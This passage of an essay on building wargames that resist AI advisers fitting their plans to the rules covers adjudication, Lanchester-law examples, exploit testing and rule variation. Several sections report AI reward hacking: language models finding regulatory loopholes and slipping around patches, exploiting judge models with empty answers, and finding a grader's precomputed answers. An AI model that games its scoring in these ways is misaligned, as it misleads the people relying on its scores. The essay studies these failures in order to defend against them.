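# Designing wargames that resist advice fitted to their rules

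## How a wargame scores advice, and how advice comes to fit the game

A wargame is a model of a conflict in which people make the decisions. Players, usually in opposing teams, study a scenario and choose what to do, and the result sets the terms of their next choice. Prussian officers developed the modern form in the 1820s, and armed forces have since used wargames to train staffs, test plans and think about wars that nobody has fought. There is no generally accepted definition. NATO's emphasises simulation, rules and data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) prefers one centred on the players, in which a wargame is a scenario-based model of warfare where events affect, and are affected by, the players' decisions.

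An AI system can act as an adviser in a wargame. It recommends a plan, someone plays it out, and the result counts for or against the system. Every wargame judges plans by rules much simpler than the world, so a reward for winning favours whatever wins under those rules. In 1981, for example, the program Eurisko won a fleet-design tournament with fleets that no admiral would have built. To counter this, a designer can try to exploit the game's rules before using it, change the rules between runs, keep the rulebook from the adviser, grade the adviser's reasoning, and check its plan against a model that someone else built. All of these methods depend on knowing how the game turns a plan into a result.

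Several people affect how a plan scores in a wargame. The sponsor is the senior officer or official who has authority over the game, defines the problem and approves the aims. A game director is responsible to the sponsor for delivering the game, and a game controller steers it during play. The players sit in groups called cells, with Blue for the friendly side and Red for the opponent. Umpires, also called adjudicators, decide what each move achieves. An adviser's score therefore depends on what the sponsor counts as success and on whether the umpires judge that it happened.

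Sponsors can press hard for a different result. The British handbook describes how FMC Corporation, a maker of armoured vehicles, commissioned a wargame at the end of the Cold War to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The team concluded that a different company would make the better partner. FMC's head disagreed and kept demanding a rethink, so the team replayed the game several times with different base assumptions, got the same answer each time, and he gave way. Rerunning the game until it agreed with him would have fitted the result to his view, which the team refused to do. The replays also showed that the conclusion held under different assumptions, which a single game could not have shown.

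### How umpires decide what happens

Adjudication, the step that decides what each move achieves, takes a few standard forms. Under rigid adjudication, the outcome follows from rules, data and procedures that the designers fixed beforehand. Under free adjudication, the umpires rule from professional judgement. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rules and lets the umpire adjust or overrule the result. *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues for the staff of the US Naval War College, compares rigid adjudication to chess and free adjudication to judging an art show. Rigid rules limit the umpire's bias but also leave less room for the unexpected. The college often prefers free adjudication because its games deal with whole campaigns, which written rules cover badly.

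Rigid adjudication can be deterministic, with one fixed result for each move, or it can use chance. The Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, a background page for a 2020 wargaming course, gives the example of a shot at a vehicle. The table gives a 12% chance of destroying the vehicle, 9% of immobilising it, 14% of knocking out its weapons and 65% of having no significant effect. The computer draws a random number, 0.18321, which falls between 0.12 and 0.21, so the vehicle is immobilised. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US defence information centre, treats formality, chance and level of detail as three separate dimensions.

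Many games have no individual vehicles. The Australian page shows a cardboard counter for a whole brigade, marked 5-4-3 for attack, defence and movement. Those three numbers are a simplified stand-in for training, morale, leadership and several thousand people. The umpire has less to judge, but only because the designer already made some of the judgements when choosing the numbers.

Free adjudication also has rules, but they are unwritten. At a 2022 forum, Pete Pellegrino of the Naval War College said that an expert umpire applies an internal rule set built from personal experience, which varies dramatically between experts (summarised in Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022, *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*). In one large game, Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and a game with two moves a day leaves umpires about two hours for each move.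 Under that pressure, an umpire may well rule differently on the same moves twice. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argued that for novel problems with little data, it is a mistake to treat adjudicators as impartial controllers, because they are in effect the dominant players. If he is right, an adviser can fit its advice to an umpire's habits as readily as to a table.

In closed adjudication, the umpires decide the outcome among themselves, without the players. In open adjudication, both sides are in the room, and the players determine the result in an exchange that resembles a guided discussion. In a related form, the matrix game, players argue for and against an action before the umpire assigns odds and rolls dice. Closed adjudication is easily confused with a closed game, in which each side receives only the information it would realistically have.

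A game can be "closed" in either sense whether or not its players have read the rules. Halsey Alfa, a research programme at the Naval War College, plays repeated games of a naval war in the Pacific using semi-rigid adjudication. Its spreadsheet tables are drawn from exercises, weapons tests, intelligence assessments and earlier student games, and every team has equal access to them. Anyone auditing a game needs to ask separately who makes the rulings, what the players see of the battle, and what they know of the adjudication model, meaning the tables, equations, software or judging instructions used to make the rulings.

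### Turning a game into a score

Professional wargamers mostly do not treat a game's result as a measurement. In the Naval War College handbook, players play to win, but the foreword says the final analysis does not rest solely on a quantitative equation. Pellegrino told the 2022 forum that people who watch the adjudicated output more than the players' decisions have their "eye on the wrong ball". Participants there agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes that are good enough for the next round of decisions, not predictions.

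Using exercises to score an AI adviser reverses that habit. The adviser receives a scenario and recommends a plan, players or software carry it out, the adjudicator rules on the results, and somebody converts the final position into a number, such as units surviving or ground held. Evaluators then treat that number as evidence that one adviser is better than another, although the outcome behind it was only meant to be plausible enough to keep a discussion moving.

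Human players also drift towards playing for the score. *Gaming the Game* (2012), Anders Frank's study of officer cadets playing educational wargames, describes an attitude called "gamer mode", in which cadets concentrate on winning and lose sight of what the game is meant to represent. An instructor can stop a cadet in gamer mode and ask what a real battalion would do, but software that learns only from the score gets no such interruption unless a designer builds one in.

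How far a score can mislead depends on which of three ways it is used. In a one-off test, one adviser plays one game, and somebody records the result and does nothing further to the adviser. The adviser's plan can fit the rules only through what the adviser already knew, which may be a lot if the game is published. In repeated selection, an organisation runs many advisers, many versions of one adviser, or many plans from a single adviser, and keeps the best scorer. In training, the results are used to change how the adviser behaves next time.

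Existing systems show all three, though rarely with an adviser in the strict sense. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with 1,208 questions drawn from a Chinese wargaming platform called MiaoSuan. On the questions about reading the battlefield, human volunteers scored 79.9 and the best model 58.2. Those models are well over a year old, so the gap is weak evidence about current ones. The benchmark is a one-off test as long as no developer tunes a model on its questions. MiaoSuan itself selects among agents. More than 1,000 AI agents and tens of thousands of people have fought over 400,000 recorded battles there, in tournaments and routine matches across 225 scenarios. An agent that rises to the top has come through a great many comparisons under one family of rules.

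An older case comes closer to scored advice. At the 2022 forum, Charles Starkey of the company Group W described a 30-game tournament between an expert wargamer and a human player who received AI recommendations. STORM, a US campaign simulation, adjudicated the games. In the first of three rounds, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the advised player lost one. The forum summary reports no result under any other combat model, so readers can't tell whether the advice was superb or just suited STORM. STORM's interface also accepted orders from agent-training software, so an AI could have been trained on the same model that adjudicated the games.

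In 2026 armed forces are bringing AI into exercises in several roles at once:

- The US Marine Corps scheduled its "Mindgame" tournament to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, with human players facing an AI opponent built by the firm Strategy Robot. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that players will also get a language model that discusses their games with them and suggests how to improve their decisions.
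- The US Air Force finished a two-week wargame, GE 26, in March. According to Jamison (2026), in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, more than 150 participants played six moves of 24 game hours each, simulations informed the adjudication, and a new platform used AI to speed up the analysis.
- League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, gave the players' seats themselves to AI systems, in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states.

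The Marine Corps review tool deserves the most attention because it advises players on how to make better decisions. If one software package supplies all the game data it works from, the tool may teach players to beat that package rather than to decide better, and the announced design includes no way to tell which it is doing.

### One plan under two laws

Suppose Blue and Red have 100 units each, all of equal quality. An adviser tells Blue to commit 20 units to splitting Red into two halves of 50, and then to fight the halves one after the other with the remaining 80. The halves cannot rejoin, and each fight continues until one side is destroyed. Whether this is good advice depends on how the game computes losses.

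The usual starting point is a pair of equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. His square law says that each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Writing B and R for the two sides' numbers and k for the common rate of killing:

dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB

Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and k, and integrating leaves B² − R² constant throughout the fight. A force's strength is thus the square of its size. The linear law makes each side's losses proportional to both numbers multiplied together:

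dB/dt = −kBR and dR/dt = −kBR

Both sides now lose units at the same rate, so B − R stays constant, and strength is simply size.

Under the square law, Blue wins the first fight with √(80² − 50²) = √3,900, or about 62.4 units left. It wins the second with √(3,900 − 2,500) = √1,400, or about 37.4 left. Under the linear law, Blue wins the first fight with 80 − 50 = 30 units left, then loses to the second half of Red, 30 against 50, leaving Red with 20.

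| Blue's plan | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Fight all of Red at once, 100 against 100 | Draw | Draw |
| Spend 20 units, split Red, fight 50 and then 50 | Blue wins with about 37 | Red wins with 20 |

In the square-law game, a united Red force of 100 units has a strength of 100², or 10,000. Two separated halves have 2,500 each, or 5,000 together, so the split halves Red's strength before the fighting starts. Blue's remaining 80 units have a strength of 6,400, and Blue could have given up as many as 29 units to cause the split and still come out ahead. In the linear game, Red's two halves still add up to 100, so the split gains Blue nothing, and Blue loses by the 20 units it gave up.

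Each law suits some kinds of fight. The square law suits those in which every unit can see and hit any enemy and shifts its fire to a new target when the old one falls, such as tanks on open ground or ships in sight of one another. The linear law suits a series of duels, as in a narrow street or a mountain pass, where extra troops have to queue behind the front rank. It also suits unaimed fire into an area, such as artillery shelling a wood, where the damage depends on both the number of guns firing and the number of targets there. Real battles mix these conditions, so a designer who needs one equation for all ground combat has to choose.

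Whether the adviser who recommends the split is exploiting the game therefore depends on the real fight. Concentrating against half the enemy is sound and very old advice if the fight would be one of aimed fire. In a house-to-house fight, the same move is an exploit because it scores well through a feature of the game that the real situation lacks. The square-law game gives the same 37-unit win in both cases.

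### The overfitting gap

Telling the cases apart takes a second game. A rule variant is a version of the game that changes some rules or abstractions and keeps the underlying problem. A held-out variant is one that the organisers use only for testing, and whose results never reach the adviser or the people training it. Advice is overfitted when it does well in the game that selected it and worse in other fair representations of the same problem. The overfitting gap puts a size on this:

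overfitting gap = score in the known game − average score on the held-out variants

Let the score be Blue's surviving units minus Red's. If the known game uses the square law and the only held-out variant uses the linear law, the split scores 37.4 in the known game and −20 in the variant, a gap of 57.4. The plain attack scores zero in both, so it has no gap. With two held-out variants, one under each law, the split averages 8.7 across them and the gap falls to 28.7.

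The average of 8.7 in the second calculation still beats the draw that Blue gets by attacking head-on, so a large gap doesn't prove that the advice is bad. The gap does prove that the score of 37.4 overstated the advice's value, and that the plan depends on an assumption about how losses work, which the sponsor should examine. A gap can also arise because the known game is easier than its variants. Designers can check for this by running a simple reference plan through all of them to see whether it has a gap too.

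The gap grows with the amount of selection, for a statistical reason that also applies to exams and investment funds. Suppose a plan's score in the known game is the sum of merit, which carries over to other fair versions of the problem, and fit, which belongs only to this game's rules. Suppose also that merit and fit vary independently across the available plans, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A plan picked at random has an expected fit of zero, so the expected gap is zero. If the top scorer is picked instead, on average half of its lead over the mean score comes from merit and half from fit.

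| Plans compared | Expected lead of the winner over the average plan, known game | Part that survives on held-out variants | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |

In this model, selection does find better plans, but the score exaggerates the improvement, and by more points the longer the search goes on. Where fit to the game varies more than merit, which seems likely when competent advisers compete in a crude game, most of the winner's lead comes from fit.

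A bell curve probably understates the problem, because exploits tend to be rare and large. Suppose one plan in 200 hits a flaw that guarantees victory, and so beats the other plans in a comparison. Testing a single plan has a 0.5% chance of finding such an exploit. Testing 100 plans has a 39% chance of finding at least one, and testing 1,000 has a chance of over 99%.

Training makes this worse because each result shifts the adviser towards plans that resemble past winners. The adviser can therefore find a rare flaw in the game in fewer attempts than random trial would need, and will then keep recommending the move that exploits it. The number of games played in training is a poor guide to how much selection has taken place, and is probably an underestimate.

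If a team compares 20 versions of an adviser on the held-out variants and ships the best, that version's average score on them is inflated for the same reason as the score on the known game. An auditor therefore needs a record of how many plans, versions and reruns anyone compared before the score was reported, and on which games.

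## Testing the game design for exploits before use

An exploit is easiest to fix before the game is used to score anyone. Once an adviser has trained on a flawed game, the designer has to repair the rules, throw away the scores and guess what else the adviser picked up. In exploit testing, people or programs with an incentive to win search the rules for exploits before the game is used. The designer treats every winning sequence of moves they find as a possible sign of a defect in the rules.

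Military wargamers call such defects pathologies. In *Wargame Pathologies*, Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) defined a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives. They divided a game into ten elements, including the scenario, database, models and rules, and listed ways each can go wrong. They warned that players who care a great deal about winning may find a "degenerative strategy", a way of playing that wins every time, usually through a flaw in the design. The designer may have defended that flaw as a necessary simplification.

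Their example is NAVTAG, a computer game once used for naval training. Its turns lasted two minutes but shortened to 30 seconds when missiles were incoming. One officer kept his radars off until he saw the turns shorten, then switched them on and shot at the missiles. A real ship gets no such signal. An adviser trained on NAVTAG could learn the same trick, and its advice to keep radars off until an attack is certain would look like good seamanship.

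### The attack, step by step

The designer first recruits people who did not build the game to look for exploits. Someone who wrote a rule knows its purpose and tends to interpret any gaps in it accordingly. A good team includes both people who know the real problem and people who are good at games, since an experienced officer may never try a move that looks silly.

The attackers then get everything: combat tables, software, judging instructions, the order of events in a turn, and the formula that turns the final position into a score. They need all of it even if the adviser will play without seeing the adjudication model, because an adviser can infer much of the model from the results of thousands of games. If an umpire rules by judgement, the attackers need that umpire's past rulings and a few hours with the umpire to try out arguments.

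How the designer rewards testers matters as much as what access they have. The designer should rank them by margin of victory, rather than ask for comments, and allow any move that the written rules permit. Testers should also be free to exploit the scoring rule. Suppose Blue has 80 units against Red's 100, the square law governs losses, and the score is Blue's survivors minus Red's. Blue scores −60 by fighting to the end and −20 by staying at home. If Blue's task is to hold a town, this score rewards Blue for not attempting it, and the designer should learn that from a tester before an adviser recommends staying at home.

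For each winning plan, the attackers log the moves, the rulings, the margin over a simple reference plan, and how many plans they tried before finding it. They should also log sensible plans that did badly. In an essay appended to a study by Weuve and colleagues, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College recalled a student game that used a computer simulation called RSAS to assess moves. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about the results, so the staff investigated and found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night, a figure that apparently dated from before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles. A tester who only wanted to win would have flown by day and not reported the problem, and an adviser trained on RSAS could have learned not to fly at night.

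Next the designer checks whether a winning plan depends on a feature that the real situation lacks. The designer replaces the suspected feature with a defensible alternative and replays the plan. If the plan still wins, the feature was not the cause. If it no longer wins, somebody who knows the real situation has to judge whether the feature holds there. For example, Blue's plan to split Red wins under the square law and loses under the linear law, so an officer who knows the ground has to judge which law fits the fight. If nobody can tell, the designer records the game's choice of law as an open assumption.

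A designer who has found an exploit can repair the feature, ban the exploit or document it. In NAVTAG, a repair would make all turns the same length. A ban would forbid players to switch on their radars in the first short turn, but it would also hamper a captain with a legitimate reason to do so. Documentation would leave the game as it is and warn the sponsor to discount any plan that depends on radar timing. Repair is the best choice where it is feasible. Documentation works only if the people who read the scores also read the warning.

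The attackers then test the whole rulebook again. They first replay the old winning strategies to check the repairs, then look for new ones.

### Eurisko and the changed rules

The best-known case of an exploit search comes from a hobby game. In *Trillion Credit Squadron*, part of the science-fiction game *Traveller*, players designed fleets of spaceships on an imaginary budget and fought each other with them. *EURISKO*, a journal article by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes a program he built to discover new concepts and rules of thumb by experiment. In June 1981 he applied it to the game's several hundred fleet rules. The resulting fleet won all six knockout rounds of the national tournament at San Mateo, California, according to the abstract of a report on the win that a forum user copied into *Rules and Game Conventions*.

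Eurisko used a small-scale version of the attack procedure. George Johnson reported in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* that the program designed ships, simulated battles, analysed each result, adjusted the fleet and tried again. It found, for example, how easily armour could protect a ship against energy guns. Lenat wrote that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen anyone play it, a remark that Eric Drexler quoted in a passage reproduced in *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet*.

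Accounts of Eurisko's winning fleet conflict. Some retellings say it won with small, agile spacecraft, but the fleet list that collins355 posted on a game publisher's forum, in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, shows 96 ships, 75 of them heavily armoured missile ships of 11,100 tons with an agility of only 2. It is also unclear how much of the design came from the program. Lenat credited himself with 60% of it and Eurisko with 40%, according to a participant in *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, who suspected that even 40% was generous. The split hardly matters to a designer who wants to copy the method, because a person working with a search program is a good attacker.

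In a draft titled *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), Doug Housman, one of the organisers, wrote that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had beaten the expected wedge-shaped battleships. He did not name Eurisko, but the description fits its fleet, whose main ships were armoured planetoids. He also reported games of more than 400 turns without a result, and proposed 15 groups of changes. Because the game was not based on a real war, the organisers had to judge it against their own idea of a sensible space battle. Several of their changes left gaps in the rules.

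| Loophole in the 1981 rules | Housman's proposed repair | What the repair left open |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles weigh nothing and never run out | 30 missiles in each one-ton triple turret, further missiles stored at 30 to the ton | At his figure of 50 kg each, 30 missiles weigh 1.5 tons, more than the turret that holds them |
| Some ships are impossible to hit or damage | A damage roll of 2 allows another roll against weaker armour | With two dice, a 2 comes up once in 36 rolls |
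| Designers buy one large battery because it loses strength a step at a time when hit | A hit destroys any turret battery outright | Ships under 500 tons keep the old rule |
| Robot pilots get round the limit on pilots | A more specific ban on robots | The draft contains no wording for it |

Housman had also calculated that 40 missiles of 50 kg make a metric ton, when the right number is 20. Two readers, signing as BE and THS, caught other problems, including a rule on damage to the largest guns that THS expected to cause disputes. Housman wrote that all the changes had been tested in the tournaments' consolation rounds. Those rounds are normally for players who have already been knocked out, so the players with the strongest fleets had probably not tried to exploit the new rules.

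The surviving copy is dated 4 February 1982 and is in a Stanford computer archive under Lenat's initials, DBL, so he had probably seen the proposals months before the next tournament. Drexler wrote that the sponsors changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat's fleet won again. It is uncertain which changes were in force. The hobby researcher petedavies, who researched both tournaments, found that accounts disagreed on whether special rules applied at all. His guess was "no" for 1981 and "probably" for 1982. He had the 1981 fleet list but was still looking for the 1982 one.

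Without that list, nobody can tell why the patches failed. In some retellings, Lenat reused the old approach under rules that the organisers had adjusted badly. In others, the 1982 fleet destroyed its own damaged ships. The second version would fit Housman's draft, which would have let players abandon damaged ships. Under BE's note on the draft, only ships still in the lines counted towards the fleet's agility, so a fleet might have become more agile by abandoning its damaged ships. In that case a patch would have created the exploit, but this is a guess.

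The two explanations call for different precautions. Replaying the 1981 fleet under the new rules would have shown whether the old exploit still worked, but finding a new one would have required a fresh search. The case is a single hobby tournament, so it shows only that one round of patches did not stop the attacker whose win had probably prompted them.

### What happens after the first patch

In two 2026 studies, researchers blocked exploits during AI training and looked at what the models did instead. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated regulatory settings. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with known loopholes, such as drug-patent law and airline ticket rules, and removed the amendments that had closed those loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, half of which were set in invented worlds. A language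 model read the rules and scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second model translated the plan into actions, worked out the consequences and scored them. After each round of training, the system turned every successful exploit into a new rule and added it to the text the model read next.

Although nobody told the model to look for loopholes, its plans rediscovered 61.25% of the historical ones, and 90.85% of the exploits it found matched a real amendment. In the airline setting, which rewarded travellers for arriving cheaply, one plan recommended booking a flight that continued past the intended city and skipping the last leg. It also recommended carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to the final stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. The plan matched nine of the ten later amendments.

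When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, scores peaked early, but the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches. Later plans often used the old mechanism while complying with the wording of the patches. Many patches had blocked the visible form of an exploit without fixing its cause. Raising the penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many the model found in total.

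A wargame designer who bans a move can expect advisers to look for a way around the ban. If a new rule forbids Blue to spend 20 or more units on splitting Red, an adviser can recommend spending 19. If 19 are enough to split Red, Blue wins under the square law with √(81² − 50² − 50²), or about 39.5 units, slightly more than the 37.4 it had left after spending 20. The designer can address the cause of the exploit by adding a rule that lets Red's halves rejoin.

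A designer with a long list of exploits and little time also has to choose which to repair first, and the one the game rewards most readily can be the wrong choice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) showed why in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model judging its answers. These judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 of these patterns, the researchers measured before training how often the model produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get what they called exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step.

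In 12 of 36 runs with seven judges, the model came to exploit its judge. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest rate of wrong acceptance by the judge in only six. The researchers then repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by rule. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest rate of wrong acceptance, and the same pattern took hold as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, and a different one took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had, in runs of 300 steps.

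Wargame designers can also use exposure, which is how often an exploit appears multiplied by how often it succeeds, to decide which exploits to fix first. Suppose the designer samples 1,000 plans from the adviser before any training. Forty use exploit A, which the adjudicator rewards 60% of the time, and three use exploit B, which succeeds 90% of the time. A yields 24 undeserved wins per 1,000 plans and B yields 2.7, so the designer would fix A first. However, Lyu and colleagues' judges could only accept or reject, while a wargame also has margins of victory. If A wins by 5 points and B by 50, the expected gains are 120 and 135 points, so the designer would fix B first. Nobody has tested this extension.

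Their evidence has other limits. The model almost never produced the empty answers unprompted (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first taught it to produce them at low rates. They used one small model and patterns they already knew about. Exposure also predicted only the first exploit to take hold, and in several runs a pattern the judge accepted more often later replaced it. So the ranking helps decide what to repair first, but it doesn't justify stopping after the top item.

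### People, search programs and language models as attackers

Human playtesters who know the subject are good at noticing absurd results, as the air commanders did with RSAS, but they are slow and expensive, and a team may get through only a few dozen games. Blind testers play from the written rules without the designer's help, so they find missing and ambiguous rules. BE and THS found several such problems just by reading. A working group of experienced wargamers recommended that designers use playtests to break a game's weak points and then fix them (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*).

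A search program can play far more games than people can, but it needs the rules as software and can't tell a brilliant plan from a ridiculous one. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Gamebreaker, a programme to automate this kind of search. DARPA defined balance by the win/loss ratio of equally skilled players, who each win about half the time in a balanced game. The teams were to build a mathematical model of balance for existing video games, identify the parameters that affect it most, and then look for the capabilities, tactics and rule changes that upset it.

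DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, led by Aurora Flight Sciences, BAE, Blue Wave AI Labs, EpiSci, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Purdue University and Radiance Technologies. Each team proposed two games, and the AI that broke the first would be tested on the second to see whether its method worked on more than one game. Five teams chose the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Northrop Grumman chose *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed simulation of air and naval combat, and described the aim as finding "broken states", in which one player gains unexpected advantages. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* reported funding of just $1 million.

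DARPA promised an update after the first phase, in early 2021. Its programme page now describes the work as complete but gives no results, and neither of its pages shows whether any method transferred to a second game.

DARPA wanted imbalance because armed forces look for unfair advantages. A designer who uses a game to score advisers would treat the same imbalances as suspected defects. But balance is a poor test of whether a game is sound. If two equally skilled players both know that missiles never run out, each wins about half the games, and the win ratio doesn't reveal the flaw. A real war may also be lopsided, in which case a faithful game should be too. A better test is to give the suspected line of play to only one of two equally skilled players. Over 100 games without draws, chance typically moves the number of wins by about 5 either way from 50, so 65 wins would be strong evidence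 that the line gives an advantage.

Language models can look for exploits in rules that exist only as text, including the judging instructions of a free or semi-rigid game. Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest starting with the simpler method, which is to sample many plans from an untrained model. This recovered 53.75% of the historical loopholes, against 61.25% after training, and in the invented worlds it did better than training, by 60.6% to 52.1%. The wording of the request also matters, as models often refused a direct request for loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score under the same rules. When asked to review its own exploits, the trained model flagged only 37% of them, so people have to do the sorting, although a language model can do much of the finding.

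Test results also depend on the model used. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models multi-step computing tasks that contained shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9% across models, so finding no exploits with one model is weak evidence that a game has none. Thaman also found that simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering the success rate. One change removed a folder where a model had found the grader's precomputed answers. A wargame designer should check the software for similar leaks before examining the combat tables.

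### Who may attack the design

Finding an exploit is of little use if the owner of the game can suppress it. Millennium Challenge 2002, run by the US Joint Forces Command, combined a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise to test three of the command's new ideas about how to fight. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that the ideas had done so badly in smaller trials that independent analysts recommended scrapping them. The command got rid of the analysts and had its own staff produce more favorable answers. It also ignored a rehearsal against a thinking opponent, led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, that should have been another warning.

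In the main event, the people who had developed the ideas oversaw the Blue, Red and control cells. When Red sank the Blue fleet, control restored it several times so that the live exercise could continue, each time removing some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own. Control promised that the analysis would record the earlier results, but the analysis did not. The deputy commander later claimed that the event had validated all three ideas. This account comes from Anderson, who served on the Red team, and Dilegge, who worked for another red team that supported the event, so both have a stake in the matter. The command's version may well differ.

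Refloating the fleet was defensible, since troops were waiting to exercise. But control then ruled out a winning strategy without deciding whether it relied on a quirk of the game or a real weakness in Blue's plan. If it was a quirk, the game needed repair, and if it was a weakness, the exercise had found the kind of problem it was meant to find. Anderson and Dilegge do not discuss which it was, though an honest log would have had to include that judgment.

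When an adviser will be scored on a game, the people who test that game for exploits should report to someone other than the designer, the sponsor or the adviser's developer. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommended an independent review board with real power to examine a game's assumptions, data, design and adjudication. They also recommended that sponsors play Red, and never Blue or the umpire. The adviser's developer has a conflict of interest, because an unreported exploit will raise the adviser's score. The developer must not see the attack log either, because it could be used to train the adviser on exploits that the designer has documented but not repaired.

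An auditor can often spot a weak test from the log alone. Signs include attackers who all come from the design team, no failed attempts, and entries that all end in a ban on one particular move. If the log contains no exploits, it is more likely that the testing was weak than that the game has none.

### How much a clean search proves

Attackers searching a game for exploits can miss flaws that an adviser finds in training. Suppose one plan in 2,000 exploits a flaw. Attackers who try 1,000 plans have a 39% chance of finding it, while an adviser that plays 20,000 games in training is almost certain to. If the attackers find nothing in 1,000 tries, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 330 plans of the kind they tried would exploit a flaw.

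Two teams searching separately can roughly estimate how many exploits remain unfound, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 exploits, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. The teams have found 16 different exploits, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find. Both teams tend to miss the hard ones, so the true total is probably higher.

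Exploits are more likely when problems are harder and advisers are stronger. Thaman found that models which hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult. A tester who uses easy scenarios, or a weaker model than the adviser, will therefore tend to find fewer exploits than the adviser will. The designer can use a copy of the adviser as an attacker, reward it for winning, and then delete it so that nothing it learned reaches the version under test. Changing the rules from run to run also limits the advantage an undiscovered exploit can give. The designer has to repeat the attack for each stronger version of the adviser, because the earlier test covers only the exploits that weaker attackers could find.

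## Changing rules and abstractions from run to run

When the designer changes the rules between runs, an exploit that testing missed works only in the runs where the rule it relies on applies. How much this helps depends on which rules change.

OpenAI applied the same idea to video games in 2019 with Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that generate new levels on demand. Agents trained on a small number of levels did much worse on new ones. Procgen varied the levels but kept each game's rules fixed. An adviser that fits its advice to the rules could pass a test like that, so a wargame designer has to vary the rules as well.

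### What a designer can change

The table runs from the shallowest kind of change to the deepest.

| What changes | Example | Exploit this can break | Exploit this leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in tables | Aircraft are 25%, 60% or 90% effective at night | Flying only by day because one figure is out of date | Any plan that relies on the form of the equation |
| Order and length of turns | Turns vary in length at random | Spotting an attack because the turns get shorter | Any plan that relies on a faulty combat table |
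| Menu of moves | A fixed list in some runs, free text in others | Repeating the one listed move that the adjudicator overvalues | Staying at home to protect the score |
| Victory conditions | Units surviving, ground held or time gained | Staying at home to protect the score | Any plan that relies on the loss equation |
| Equations | The square law, the linear law or something in between | Splitting an enemy where that gains nothing | Any flaw that all the equations share |

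Numbers are the easiest thing to change, but even a hundred runs with different numbers may test a plan poorly. For example, changing the common killing rate k doesn't affect the result of Blue's plan to spend 20 of its 100 units on splitting Red. With ten times the killing rate, the fight ends ten times sooner and leaves the same survivors.

Varying the quality of each side's weapons changes how many units survive. Let one Blue unit destroy Red units at rate b, and one Red unit destroy Blue units at rate r. Under the square law, bB² − rR² stays constant during a fight, where B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units. A head-on attack leaves a balance of 10,000b − 10,000r, and the split leaves 6,400b − 5,000r. Blue wins with the split when b/r is above 0.78, and does better with it than with a head-on attack when b/r is below 1.39.

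A designer who draws b/r at random between 0.8 and 1.2 therefore gets a different battle in every run, but the split is the better plan in all of them. At 0.8, it leaves Blue with 12 units, whereas in a head-on attack Red would have won with 45 left. None of these runs tests the square law, which gives the plan its advantage.

Testing the law means changing the equation. A family of laws can show where the advice stops working:

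dB/dt = −kRB^(2−n) and dR/dt = −kBR^(2−n)

Setting n to 2 gives the square law, and setting it to 1 gives the linear law. For values in between, Bⁿ − Rⁿ stays constant, so a force's strength is its size raised to the power n. The split beats the head-on draw when 80ⁿ is greater than 2 × 50ⁿ, which is true when n is above about 1.47.

| n | Blue's survivors minus Red's after the split |
|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | +37.4 |
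| 1.75 | +24.0 |
| 1.5 | +4.1 |
| 1.25 | −13.8 |
| 1 (linear law) | −20 |

The threshold lets a sponsor replace a vague worry about realism with a question an analyst can work on: did losses in similar fights behave as if n were above or below 1.47? Battle records may be too rough to answer it, but the sponsor would still know which assumption the plan depends on.

### Variants that should change the advice, and variants that should not

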